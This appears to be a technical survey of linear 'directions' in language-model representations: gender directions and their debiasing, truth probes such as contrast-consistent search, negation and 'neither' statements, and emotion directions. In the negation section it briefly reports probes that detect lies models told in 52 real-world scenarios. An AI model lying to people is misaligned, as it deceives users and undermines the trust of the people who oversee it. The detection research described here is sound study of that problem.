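Gender lacks a fairly clear test like the one for grammatical number, where a verb either agrees with its subject or doesn't. Researchers use "gender" for several properties, each with its own possible contrasts.

| Kind of gender | Possible contrast | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a noun | "grandfather" and "grandmother" | Only "grandfather" is also a verb |
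| Pronoun | "he" and "she" | Older texts use "he" for people in general |
| Grammatical gender | Spanish "libro" (book) and "mesa" (table) | The objects themselves |
| Name | "John" and "Mary" | The typical age of people with each name |
| Occupational stereotype | "captain" and "nurse" | The jobs |
| Writing style | "Compose an email" and "Let's compose an email together" | Directness |

Two studies of "gender" may be about different features. Lee and colleagues point out that Park and colleagues compared words like "king" and "queen", while work on Claude 3 Sonnet used sentences like "I asked the nurse a question, and". Even within one conversation, gender can belong to the speaker, the listener or the person they are discussing. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020) criticises lists of gendered words for mixing up these three.

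### A direction from ten word pairs

The best-known gender direction comes from word embeddings rather than hidden states. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used 300-entry vectors that a network had learned from Google News articles. They chose ten word pairs to define gender and first tested each pair alone. Crowd workers suggested the test words, which were either female or male by definition, such as "waitress", or had a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". For the she–he pair, the researchers classified a word as female if its vector was closer to "she" than to "he", and they used the other pairs the same way. The table shows the accuracy of four pairs.

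| Pair | Words gendered by definition | Words gendered by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| she–he | 92% | 89% |
| mother–father | 91% | 85% |
| female–male | 84% | 75% |
| Mary–John | 75% | 87% |

The names did better on stereotypes than on definitions, while "female" and "male" did better on definitions, so the pairs seem to capture somewhat different things. The differences between the vectors in each pair were not parallel either. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to random variation in word counts, second meanings (one can "grandfather" a regulation), and biases specific to each pair.

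They combined the pairs with principal component analysis. They measured both words of each pair from the pair's midpoint, so every difference entered the analysis once in each direction. This avoids the problem described earlier, where subtracting the average difference removes the feature. The first component explained far more of the variation than any other, and they took it as the gender direction g.

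They then removed the component along g from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition and rescaled each result to length 1. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" to differ only along g, which makes "babysit" equally similar to both.

Crowd workers judged 19% of the 150 strongest she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the removal and 6% after it. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to ..." changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy hardly changed.

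### What remained after the removal

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that this method mostly hides the bias. They took the 500 most female and 500 most male words by their original scores, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby vectors without using labels. After the removal, two groups still matched the original female and male words with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It recovered the original gender with 89% accuracy, compared with 98% before.

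For example, suppose the first entry of each vector is its score along g, and the second measures some other property that female-stereotyped words share. If "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8), "receptionist" at (0.5, 0.7) and "captain" at (−0.5, −0.6), setting the first entry to zero leaves only the second entries, 0.8, 0.7 and −0.6. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

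This is consistent with the earlier result that removing the difference of means stops every linear probe, because that result applies only to the two classes whose means one subtracts. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed g from pairs like "she" and "he", and the difference between stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "captain" may point in a different direction. Gonen and Goldberg's classifier was not linear, so it could have used information that no linear probe can use. But k-means divides two groups with a flat boundary, so a linear probe could have separated those 1,000 words at least as well as k-means did.

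In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) showed that, under idealised conditions, removing every direction spanned by the differences between chosen word pairs gives the same vectors as training on a text in which the other words are equally associated with both members of each pair. Removing only the first component is not enough. The guarantee covers only the chosen pairs, so removing the man–woman difference does not guarantee equal association with policeman and policewoman.

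Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it. Their results support this, at least for word embeddings. A high score on g is good evidence that a word has a gender association, but the association may remain even after removing g has reduced the score to zero.

### Different seed words, different directions

The words that define the two classes are called seed words. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how much they matter in a popular association test, which scores a word w with a male seed x and a female seed y as

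cos(w, x) − cos(w, y).

This amounts to scaling all the vectors to length 1, then projecting w onto the direction from y to x. They compared "door" with "curtain" on several such directions.

| Seed words | Gap between the two scores | More male word |
|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | door |
| boyish, girlish | 0.042 | door |
| man, woman | 0.071 | curtain |

In the test, the first and third results were highly significant and the second was inconclusive, although the second gap is twice as large as the first. With one word on each side, the test has only two arrangements to compare, so its p-value must be 0 or 0.5, depending on which word comes first. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose these seeds to expose the problem. Averaging over many pairs would reduce it.

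Longer lists can still separate the two classes poorly. Antoniak and Mimno (*Bad Seeds*, 2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 papers. To test a pair of sets, they ranked the whole vocabulary along the resulting direction and measured how far apart the two sets' average ranks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair made up of family words such as "sister" and "brother" scored 0.909. Another published pair, with words like "countrywoman", "sororal" and "witches" on the female side, scored 0.375.

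They also recomputed the direction of Bolukbasi and colleagues on about ten weeks of *New York Times* articles from 2016. The female end had "herself", "her" and "pregnant". The male end had "himself" and "his", but also "pitching", "baseball" and "syndergaard", the surname of a New York Mets pitcher. None of the seed words relates to sport, so in a small body of text the direction may also reflect what the men in it happened to be doing.

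When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, matching "she" with "father" for instance, no single component dominated any more. The dominant component in the original pairs is therefore some evidence that female and male words differ in a consistent way. The difference of means can't provide this evidence because it ignores the pairing.

Using names to define the direction can mix age with gender. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) found that a direction from names reduced gender bias about as well as one from word pairs, but that names were also associated with age. Antoniak and Mimno cite work by Sedoc and Ungar in which changing the type of seed word, such as from pronouns to names, sometimes produced an age direction instead of a gender one.

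### Grammatical gender

In Spanish and German, nouns for objects also have a gender, so one can compute a grammatical gender direction without using words for people. *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (2026) does this in three ways, using class averages, discriminant analysis, or a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin.

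The direction for grammatical gender can differ from the direction for people's gender. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) describes a 2019 study in which Zhou and colleagues computed both. Female and male job titles lay symmetrically around zero on the grammatical direction, but the female titles were further from zero than the male ones on the direction for people.

Grammatical gender can still affect how image generators depict people. *Beyond Content* (2025) tested prompts in languages with grammatical gender. When the key word was masculine, the share of male-looking people in the images was 13 to 75.5 percentage points higher than with English prompts. A direction that mixes grammatical gender with the gender of people could therefore affect a system's output as well as how researchers label the direction.

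### Is male the default?

Female and male words are often not mirror images, even in English. Ethayarajh and colleagues computed gender scores for word vectors learned from Wikipedia, where a positive score means male.

| Word | Score | Word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.200 | queen | −0.826 |
| dad | 0.217 | mom | −0.648 |
| doctor | −0.059 | nurse | −1.047 |

"Queen" is about four times as far from zero as "king". In this case zero has a meaning, because for a single seed pair x and y, the score of a word w is roughly proportional to

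log [p(w | x) / p(w | y)],

where p(w | x) is the probability of finding w near x. A score of zero means that w is equally likely near either seed. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimated the scores that the text alone would predict, and these were already lopsided, at 0.058 for "king" and −0.365 for "queen". Training then exaggerated both.

"Nurse" scores as more female than "queen", although only "queen" is female by definition, so the score doesn't separate words that are female by definition from words that are merely associated with women. In the Google News vectors, even "male" fell on the female side of zero, perhaps because of phrases like "male nurse".

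These lopsided scores look like a privative opposition, with female as the marked value. Klein and colleagues looked for the same pattern in hidden states. They trained a BERT model on 26 million words of Dutch books and fitted a support vector machine to its final hidden states for words such as "koning" (king) and "koningin" (queen). The classifier separated female from male words with over 92% accuracy, even on words that were not in its training data.

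Klein and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each of the 768 entries of the hidden state. Many of these classifiers recognised most of the male words, but few recognised most of the female ones. They infer that male is a diffuse default and female a more specific mark, and that the two are not opposite poles. A simpler explanation is that a classifier with little information may give nearly every word the same label. If that label is "male", for instance because the sample has more male examples, the classifier will recognise male words well and female words badly, regardless of how the model represents them.

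In their other, more revealing experiment, they gave the model sentences like "De vrouw is een loodgieter" (the woman is a plumber) and scored the hidden state of the job title on the gender direction. Dutch has a neutral form for most jobs and a female form for some, such as "verpleegster" for a female nurse. Klein and colleagues report how often the score matched the subject's gender, which the table converts into how often the job title scored as female.

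| Job title | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male job, neutral form | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly female job, neutral form | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly male job, female form | – | 83% |
| Mostly female job, female form | – | 97% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman had almost no effect on the score. The score depended on the job and the ending of the word, so this direction measured stereotype and word form rather than the gender of the person in the sentence. The model may still have represented the person's gender elsewhere, such as along another direction or at the word "vrouw". The model is also small by current standards, and a larger one might use the context better.

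The male default is harder to confirm from these figures. Klein and colleagues' formula for the score leaves out the classifier's offset, so a score of zero may not be the boundary between female and male words.

Most evidence from newer systems is about their output. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which doesn't mark gender, into languages such as Spanish that do. All the systems tended to use masculine job titles. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) found that translation models often used the masculine form for stereotypically male jobs even when the text contained "she".

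Outside translation, the asymmetry varies between models, so a default found in one may not hold in another. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) measured how often models attribute a stereotyped phrase to the opposite gender. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed masculine phrases to women more often than feminine phrases to men. Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 showed the reverse, and Qwen3.6 never attributed a masculine phrase to a woman.

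### People and words outside the two classes

A female–male direction also gives a score to "table", to singular "they" and to words for non-binary people, whose gender is neither simply female nor simply male. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) stress that pronouns don't correspond one-to-one with genders. Some non-binary people use "she" or "he", and some use several sets of pronouns, so a direction based on pronouns can't distinguish non-binary people from women or men who use the same pronouns.

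A word can score near the midpoint because it is strongly associated with both genders or because it has almost no association with either. In the embeddings that Dev and colleagues studied, "doctor" had a cosine similarity of 0.809 with "man" and 0.791 with "woman", so it was strongly associated with both words and fairly neutral between them. A word with similarities of 0.018 and 0 would have the same difference of 0.018, but almost no association with either gender. To tell these cases apart, we have to look at the two similarities as well as their difference.

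The same problem arises if we score words for people on a contrast between two jobs.

| Word | Similarity to "doctor" | Similarity to "nurse" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.809 | 0.616 | 0.193 |
| woman | 0.791 | 0.746 | 0.045 |
| nonbinary | 0.037 | 0.129 | −0.092 |

"Nonbinary" has the strongest association with nursing if we look only at the difference between its similarities to the two jobs. But both similarities are so low that this probably means very little.

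The likely cause is a lack of data. Dev and colleagues counted over 15 million uses of "he" in English Wikipedia but only about 4,500 of "xe", a newer gender-neutral pronoun. Most uses of "xe" referred to a company called Xe. In the embeddings, the nearest neighbours of "xe" were fragments like "gtx" and "xf".

"They" has 4.9 million uses, but most are plural. A single vector for "they" averages over groups, individuals of unknown gender and non-binary individuals, so a score near the middle of the female-versus-male direction could come from any of these. A model with hidden states could in principle use context to separate them, but BERT did so only partly. Dev and colleagues gave it sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for her appointment", followed by a sentence with the pronoun missing. BERT's top choice was correct 86% of the time for "he", 79% for "she" and 52% for "they".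 Part of the drop may be grammatical, since the published template continues with "was", which doesn't fit "they".

*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) found that, within each group of models it tested, the largest model associated "man" and "woman" with male and female sex characteristics more strongly than the smallest did.

Adding a third class would help locate the midpoint, but Dev and colleagues object to treating non-binary people as one uniform category. They question whether models should represent gender as a set of discrete values.

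### Is one direction good enough?

A single direction ranks words reasonably well. Bolukbasi and colleagues scored occupations from "homemaker" to "maestro" on the she–he direction in two sets of embeddings built from different texts with different training methods. The rankings had a correlation of 0.81 with each other and 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that replacing man–woman with king–queen should barely change the scores, provided the pairs have similar differences. The male–female pairs that Park and colleagues tested in Llama-2 largely met this condition.

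However, Ethayarajh and colleagues got better results with two directions. They computed one from pairs that differ in gender by definition, such as man–woman, and the other from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor–midwife. They removed gender only from words that scored higher on the stereotype direction than on the definitional one, ignoring sign. This preserved 95% of the stronger legitimate analogies, such as king–queen, and 37% of the stereotyped ones. The original method relied on a partly automatic list of gendered words, which included "wolf cub" but left out "godfather". It preserved 17% of the stronger legitimate analogies and 80% of the stereotyped ones. The comparison suggests that gender by definition and gender by stereotype are different enough to separate, even if a single direction picks up both.

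The writer's gender may need another direction. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe" and "we", and one without them. Across four models, the first style tended to get replies in simpler language. Signing the request with a woman's or a man's name had no such effect.

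In Llama-3.2-3B, Van Koevering and Field found information about names and style in nearly the same parts of the network, and they suggest that the model may use style as a proxy for gender. But two features can share a layer and still have different directions, and a model could respond to hesitant wording without associating it with women. They argue that, in either case, debiasing methods that focus on names and pronouns are not enough to remove the effect.

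## Are true and false opposite ends of one axis?

In classical logic, every statement is either true or false, and its negation has the opposite value. Truth should therefore fit an axis with two opposite ends better than number or gender does. Researchers have tested this fit more directly for truth than for any other feature, partly because a popular method for finding truth directions assumes it.

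### A probe without labels

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a truth direction without any labels for which statements are true. It takes a claim such as "Cats are mammals" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one of the two is right. As in logistic regression, a linear probe turns each text's hidden state into a number between 0 and 1, which researchers interpret as the probability that the text is true. If p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities for the "Yes" and "No" texts, training minimises the sum of two losses, as Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) explain in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*:

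- **Consistency:** (p₊ + p₋ − 1)²
- **Confidence:** min(p₊, p₋)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to every text, so the confidence loss pushes one of the two towards zero.

| p₊ and p₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
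| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

If a model has no information about a claim, a probe might reflect this with the output in the second row (either answer could be right) or the third (the model supports neither answer). Both losses penalise these outputs, which discourages the probe from representing a third value besides true and false.

Nothing in the losses refers to truth, so any feature with opposite values in the two texts satisfies them equally well. The most obvious such feature is whether the text ends in "Yes". To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" hidden state from the "Yes" texts and the average "No" hidden state from the "No" texts. Other features can remain, and Schouten and Bloem cite proofs by Farquhar and colleagues that CCS can find features other than truth.

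### Which loss does the work?

Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b using nine datasets, with 30 random initialisations per dataset. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations across the 30 runs.

| Dataset | At the answer word | At the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
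| Cities and countries | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

They then removed one loss at a time on the first five datasets. With only the confidence loss, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency loss, it fell to 60–70%. This is surprising because the confidence loss was only meant to rule out the trivial solution. When Schouten and Bloem ruled that solution out in other ways, accuracy with the consistency loss alone was still only 58–77%.

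They attribute this to consistency being too easy to achieve. Along a direction in which the hidden states barely vary, every text scores close to zero, so every probability is close to 0.5 and every pair sums to about one. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions in which the hidden states vary a lot. In a well-made set of pairs, the largest variation often comes from the contrast itself.

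CCS can therefore be very accurate even when its central assumption contributes little. A score of 99% on cities is good evidence that Llama-2-7b separates true from false statements about cities, but it does little to show that the model itself has two probabilities that sum to one.

Schouten and Bloem's equations produce a ranked list of directions and measure how strongly the pairs contrast along each one. For the Amazon reviews, the first direction was clearly stronger than the others. For the datasets on which CCS was unreliable, several directions had similar strengths, which suggests that CCS failed because the pairs differed in more than one feature.

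They examined COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, in detail. One item asks what happened after "A man cut in front of me in the long line", with the options "I confronted him" and "I smiled at him". The strongest direction scored these 2.3 and −2.9, and the other extreme examples also showed it separating unpleasant events from pleasant ones. The second direction picked the right answer 70% of the time, slightly more than the best CCS run at 68%. So the model represented some information about the right answer, and sentiment was a confound. It is less clear whether RTE fails for a similar reason, because they identified the competing feature only for COPA.

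### Negation turns the axis

Even a probe that finds truth in simple statements can fail on their negations, as Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal* (2024), explain this with two dimensions. One is a general truth direction, t_G. The other, t_P, also separates true from false, but its sign flips when the statement contains a negation. If τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, a hidden state is roughly

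h = μ + τ t_G + τ s t_P,

where μ is a constant. Suppose that μ is zero, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2):

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Negated | (1, −2) | (−1, 2) |

The difference of means for affirmative statements is (2, 4). It gives true negated statements a score of −6 and false ones +6, so it misclassifies every negated statement. If we add an equal number of negated statements, the difference of means becomes (2, 0), which classifies all four groups correctly. In a comment on *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, one of the three researchers warned that, for this reason, a classifier trained without negations would not generalise to them.

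They found the two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. A classifier built on it reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 93.8% on lies that a model told in 52 real-world scenarios.

It is doubtful whether the general truth direction, t_G, is elementary, meaning a feature the model represents separately. The four points in the table would also fit if the model had one truth direction for affirmative statements, (1, 2), and another for negated ones, (1, −2). t_G would then be just the average of the two.

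A third possibility is that the model first represents whether the claim without "not" is true, which is what t_P tracks, and then reverses the answer if there is a negation. It would judge "Riga is not in Estonia" true because "Riga is in Estonia" is false. Schouten and Bloem found separate directions in Llama-2-7b for the truth of the statement, the truth of the claim without "not", and the presence of a negation. The three are perpendicular, which they emphasise, but their method can only produce perpendicular directions. To find out which of the three the model computes from the others, one would have to change one of them and see whether the others change too.

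Under either description, true and false remain exact opposites here, because changing τ from +1 to −1 reverses both terms of the formula. The second dimension makes the axis between true and false point in a different direction in negated statements than in affirmative ones.

### Does the probe respond to "not"?

Sadiekh and colleagues extended CCS to check whether a probe treats opposite statements as opposites. Their pairs contrast harmful with safe claims instead of false with true ones, so their results bear on truth only indirectly. They add "Yes" and "No" to both claims, which gives four probabilities per pair, and compute a contradiction index:

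(P(yes) for claim 1 × P(yes) for claim 2) + (P(no) for claim 1 × P(no) for claim 2).

If the probe assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.92 for one claim and 0.14 for its opposite, and "No" the remainder, the index is about 0.20. If the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.85 and 0.88, the index is about 0.77, because the probe assigns "Yes" a high probability for both claims.

A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, whereas switching between negated and reworded pairs changed it by 0.07. The probes therefore responded to something about "not". That could be its meaning, but the probes may also have responded to how unusual "ttt" is in a sentence. Other random strings have the same problem, so an ordinary word such as "also" would have been a better replacement.

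### Statements about places that don't exist

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, make the most direct case against a single axis. They call a statement true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, and false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support. A statement with too little support on both sides is neither. A probe with one axis, they argue, assumes that

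P(statement) = 1 − P(negation),

which forces every statement towards one side.

This argument alone is not decisive. The equation holds for any ordinary probability, and a model with no information could satisfy it by giving 0.5 to both sides. Statements that are neither true nor false would then sit at the midpoint of the axis, like the middle vowel in Trubetzkoy's gradual oppositions. To rule out a single axis, we need to know where these statements lie.

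Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed statements no model could have learned about, so they invented names. They split real names into short letter sequences, measured how often one sequence follows another, and generated new names with the same statistics. For cities, they generated 500 names and kept the 219 that neither a geographical database nor a web search could match to a real place. They then paired these cities with invented countries at random, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They did the same for medicines and nouns. Including true and false statements about real things, the full dataset had 22,655 statements, about half of them negated.

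They first tested the mass-mean probe, trained on true and false statements only. To give it a third option, they counted a statement as "neither" if its score was not typical of exactly one of the two classes. That rule should catch statements midway between two well-separated classes. It caught few of the invented cities:

| Model | Called true | Called false | Called neither |
|---|---|---|---|
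| Gemma-2-9B, chat version | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 79% | 16% |

These statements mostly did not fall at the midpoint, and the side they fell on depended on the model. We would expect this if they differed from ordinary statements mainly in some other property, which happened to shift them towards "true" in one model and "false" in the other.

### Three probes instead of one

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's alternative uses three probes, which separate true statements from all others, false statements from all others, and "neither" statements from all others. A softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. They train each probe in three steps:

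1. Fit a support vector machine to all the tokens of each statement, assuming that only a few of them carry the signal.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens from the part that settles the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
3. Train an ordinary support vector machine with those tokens as the positive examples.

They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

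| Method | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Mass-mean probe with third option | 0.68 | 0.55 | about 0.4 |
| Three probes | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The comparison favours the three probes because only they were trained on "neither" statements. A simpler three-way classifier that read only the last token did about as well in this comparison, so most of the improvement probably comes from the third class rather than the choice of tokens.

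The three probes also transferred between topics, though unevenly. Those trained on word meanings scored 0.90 on cities, while those trained on cities scored only 0.63 on word meanings.

### Are true and false asymmetric?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. Their main evidence is that the "true" and "false" probes don't point in opposite directions. Opposite directions would span one dimension, but the probes' effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they span, was 1.93 out of a possible 2.

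This doesn't follow, because each probe's comparison class includes the "neither" statements. Suppose that true statements average (1, 0), false ones (−1, 0) and "neither" statements (0, 1.73). True and false are then perfect mirror images. With classes of equal size and differences of means, the two directions are

- true against the rest: (1, 0) − (−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, −0.87)
- false against the rest: (−1, 0) − (0.5, 0.87) = (−1.5, −0.87).

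The true and false directions are 120 degrees apart, although true and false are symmetric. The directions would be opposites if the "neither" statements averaged (0, 0), the midpoint. Support vector machines weigh examples differently, but the "neither" statements affect them too. The result is therefore better evidence that the "neither" statements lie off the line between true and false than that true and false are not opposites. That would still be an important finding if the position of the "neither" statements reflects their truth value.

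### A third truth value or an unfamiliar name?

In these datasets, a probe that separates "neither" statements from true and false ones may be detecting unfamiliar names rather than missing truth values. Every "neither" statement contains two invented names, and no true or false statement contains any, so a probe for either property would score equally well. A probe for unfamiliar names would also transfer from cities to medicines, since the invented medicine "Alostat" is as unfamiliar as the invented city "Staakess".

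An invented country name is enough to identify a "neither" statement, because statements about real cities always name a real country. This cue remains even though half of the 1,400 real cities are a random sample of smaller places, which a model may have learned little about.

Two other kinds of statement would separate the explanations:

| | Familiar names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Truth value settled | Riga is in Latvia | Staakess is in Marbate, after a text that states this |
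| Truth value not settled | Riga has an even number of trees | Staakess is in Marbate, with no such text |

The "neither" probe should score the bottom row higher than the top row if it responds to missing truth values, and the right column higher than the left if it responds to unfamiliarity. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation and suggest more natural examples, such as statements about events that happened after a model was trained.

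### Sentences with a truth-value gap

Some sentences have no clear truth value even when every word is familiar and all the facts are known. Suppose a card has five hearts, three of them red. "The hearts were red" isn't true, but "The hearts weren't red" isn't true either. Linguists call this a truth-value gap. "All the hearts were red" has no gap and is false.

*Neither True nor False* (Nakshbandi, An and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,000 items of this kind to seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which could answer "True", "False" or "Neither". The study measured the models' answers, not their hidden states. The models were nearly perfect on sentences with "all" and on groups in which every member was alike. On mixed groups, however, each model answered "Neither" to both the sentence and its negation in at most 15% of cases. Pooled together, the models answered "Neither" to 40% of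 the positive sentences but only 8% of the negated ones.

Explaining the rule in the prompt affected the models very differently. The share of cases in which Yi-1.5 recognised the gap rose from 1% to 56%, while the share in which Llama-3.1 answered "False" to both sentences rose from 54% to 99%.

Nakshbandi and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a bias towards two truth values. But the pattern doesn't fit the assumption behind CCS either, because a model can use only two labels without treating a sentence and its negation as opposites. Four of the seven models most often called both false, which corresponds to the last row of the table of losses, where both probabilities are low.

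A model might represent the gap in its hidden states and still answer "False", since the answer also depends on how it interprets the instructions. It would be useful to train a truth probe on ordinary plural sentences and apply it to these. If their hidden states lay off the true-false axis, unfamiliar names could not be the reason.

### The case for one truth direction

Defenders of a single direction can accept much of this evidence, because many of the failures come from probes trained on narrow data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues describe the concern that such probes pick up accidental correlations in particular datasets. This can happen even if the model has a general truth direction. For example, adding negated statements to the training data is enough to recover one direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements.

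There is also evidence that models use such directions. A direction that Marks and Tegmark derived from statements about cities changed how Llama-2 judged statements about Spanish words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad ran a similar test on the 48 combinations of their 16 models and three topics. They moved the hidden state along a truth direction just before the end of a statement, then measured how much more this changed the probability of the correct ending than that of a random one.

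| Direction | Average effect | Combinations with a significant effect |
|---|---|---|
| "True" probe of the three | 0.44 | 41 of 48 |
| Bürger and colleagues' method | 0.41 | 40 of 48 |
| Mass-mean probe | 0.16 | 24 of 48 |

Bürger and colleagues' method uses only true and false statements, and its effect was almost as large as the three-way method's. The mass-mean probe's weak result counts against the simplest version of the defence. However, the step size depended on the spread of each probe's scores, so the steps may not be comparable between probes.

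The best defence of the view that true and false are opposites adds a second axis, which represents whether the model has any grounds for judging a statement. Statements about invented cities would then lie far out on the second axis, while true and false could still be exact opposites on the first. None of the experiments above rules this out. A stronger challenge would come from "neither" statements that contain familiar names and lie among the false ones on the truth axis. The opposition would then be privative, meaning that true statements have a feature that false and "neither" statements both lack.

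## How does the choice of comparison class change the meaning?

The probe for true statements in the previous section pointed in a new direction once its comparison class included statements about invented cities. This can happen with any feature. If a, b and c are the average hidden states of three classes, then

(a − c) − (a − b) = b − c.

Replacing b with c therefore changes the difference of means by b − c, which doesn't depend on a, so the direction can change even when the target class stays the same.

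As in the earlier example of mammals and birds, anything a and b share cancels, leaving every average difference between them in the direction, including any we didn't intend.

### Happy compared with what?

Suppose hidden states have three entries, which track how positive a text is, how emotional it is, and how much it resembles a story. Happy stories average (2, 2, 3). The table compares them with five other classes.

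| Comparison class | Its average | Direction to happy | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad stories | (−2, 2, 3) | (4, 0, 0) | Is the text happy or sad? |
| Stories about other emotions | (−1, 2, 3) | (3, 0, 0) | Is it happiness or another emotion? |
| All stories that aren't happy | (−1, 1, 3) | (3, 1, 0) | Is it happy or not? |
| Neutral stories | (0, 0, 3) | (2, 2, 0) | Is it happy or unemotional? |
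| Random web text | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 3) | Does it resemble happy stories in any way? |

The direction from sad to happy stories has no emotional component, because happy and sad stories are equally emotional. Adding it to a neutral story would make the story more positive but no more emotional. The direction from neutral to happy stories includes emotion, but sad and neutral stories both score 0 on it, so it doesn't separate them.

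The direction from random text is the least specific. A neutral story scores 9 on it, while a happy social media post at (2, 2, 0) scores only 8, because the post isn't a story.

The comparison class also affects whether happy and sad look like opposites. Their directions are 58 degrees apart when measured from random text, 90 degrees apart when measured from neutral stories, and exactly opposite when measured from the average of happy and sad stories. The last result would hold for any two classes, since their average is always halfway between them.

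### One class against all the others

Studies of emotion often use many classes at once. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) instead subtracts the average of all 171 of its emotions, including the target. These amount to the same method, because with n classes and an overall average μ,

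a − (average of the others) = n/(n − 1) × (a − μ).

The two vectors differ only in length. The direction's meaning depends on which emotions are on the list. In the eight-emotion study, the comparison class for joy includes love, excitement and gratitude as well as sadness, anger, fear and disgust. If each positive emotion scores +1 for positivity and each negative one −1, joy is 2 points more positive than sadness but only 1.14 points more positive than the other seven on average. The joy direction therefore reflects positivity less than it would if joy were compared with sadness alone, and reflects more of how joy differs from emotions like gratitude.

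An average of several emotions is also not the same as a lack of emotion. In the example, the average of happy and sad stories is (0, 2, 3), which is as emotional as either. The direction from that average to happy stories would still favour happiness over sadness, so steering with it could work well even though the average isn't neutral. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) treats the average of six emotions as a neutral baseline and supports this by showing that its directions produce the intended emotion 91% of the time, but this success rate doesn't show that the baseline is neutral.

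Some researchers go further than subtracting a neutral average and use neutral texts to identify whole directions to remove. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) collects hidden states from 40 neutral stories and removes from each emotion vector its components along the directions that characterise those states. The replication study does the same, removing enough directions to account for half of the variation among neutral texts. If some neutral stories are set on sunny days and others in the rain, positivity could be among the directions removed. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* acknowledges that this removal may discard information about sentiment.

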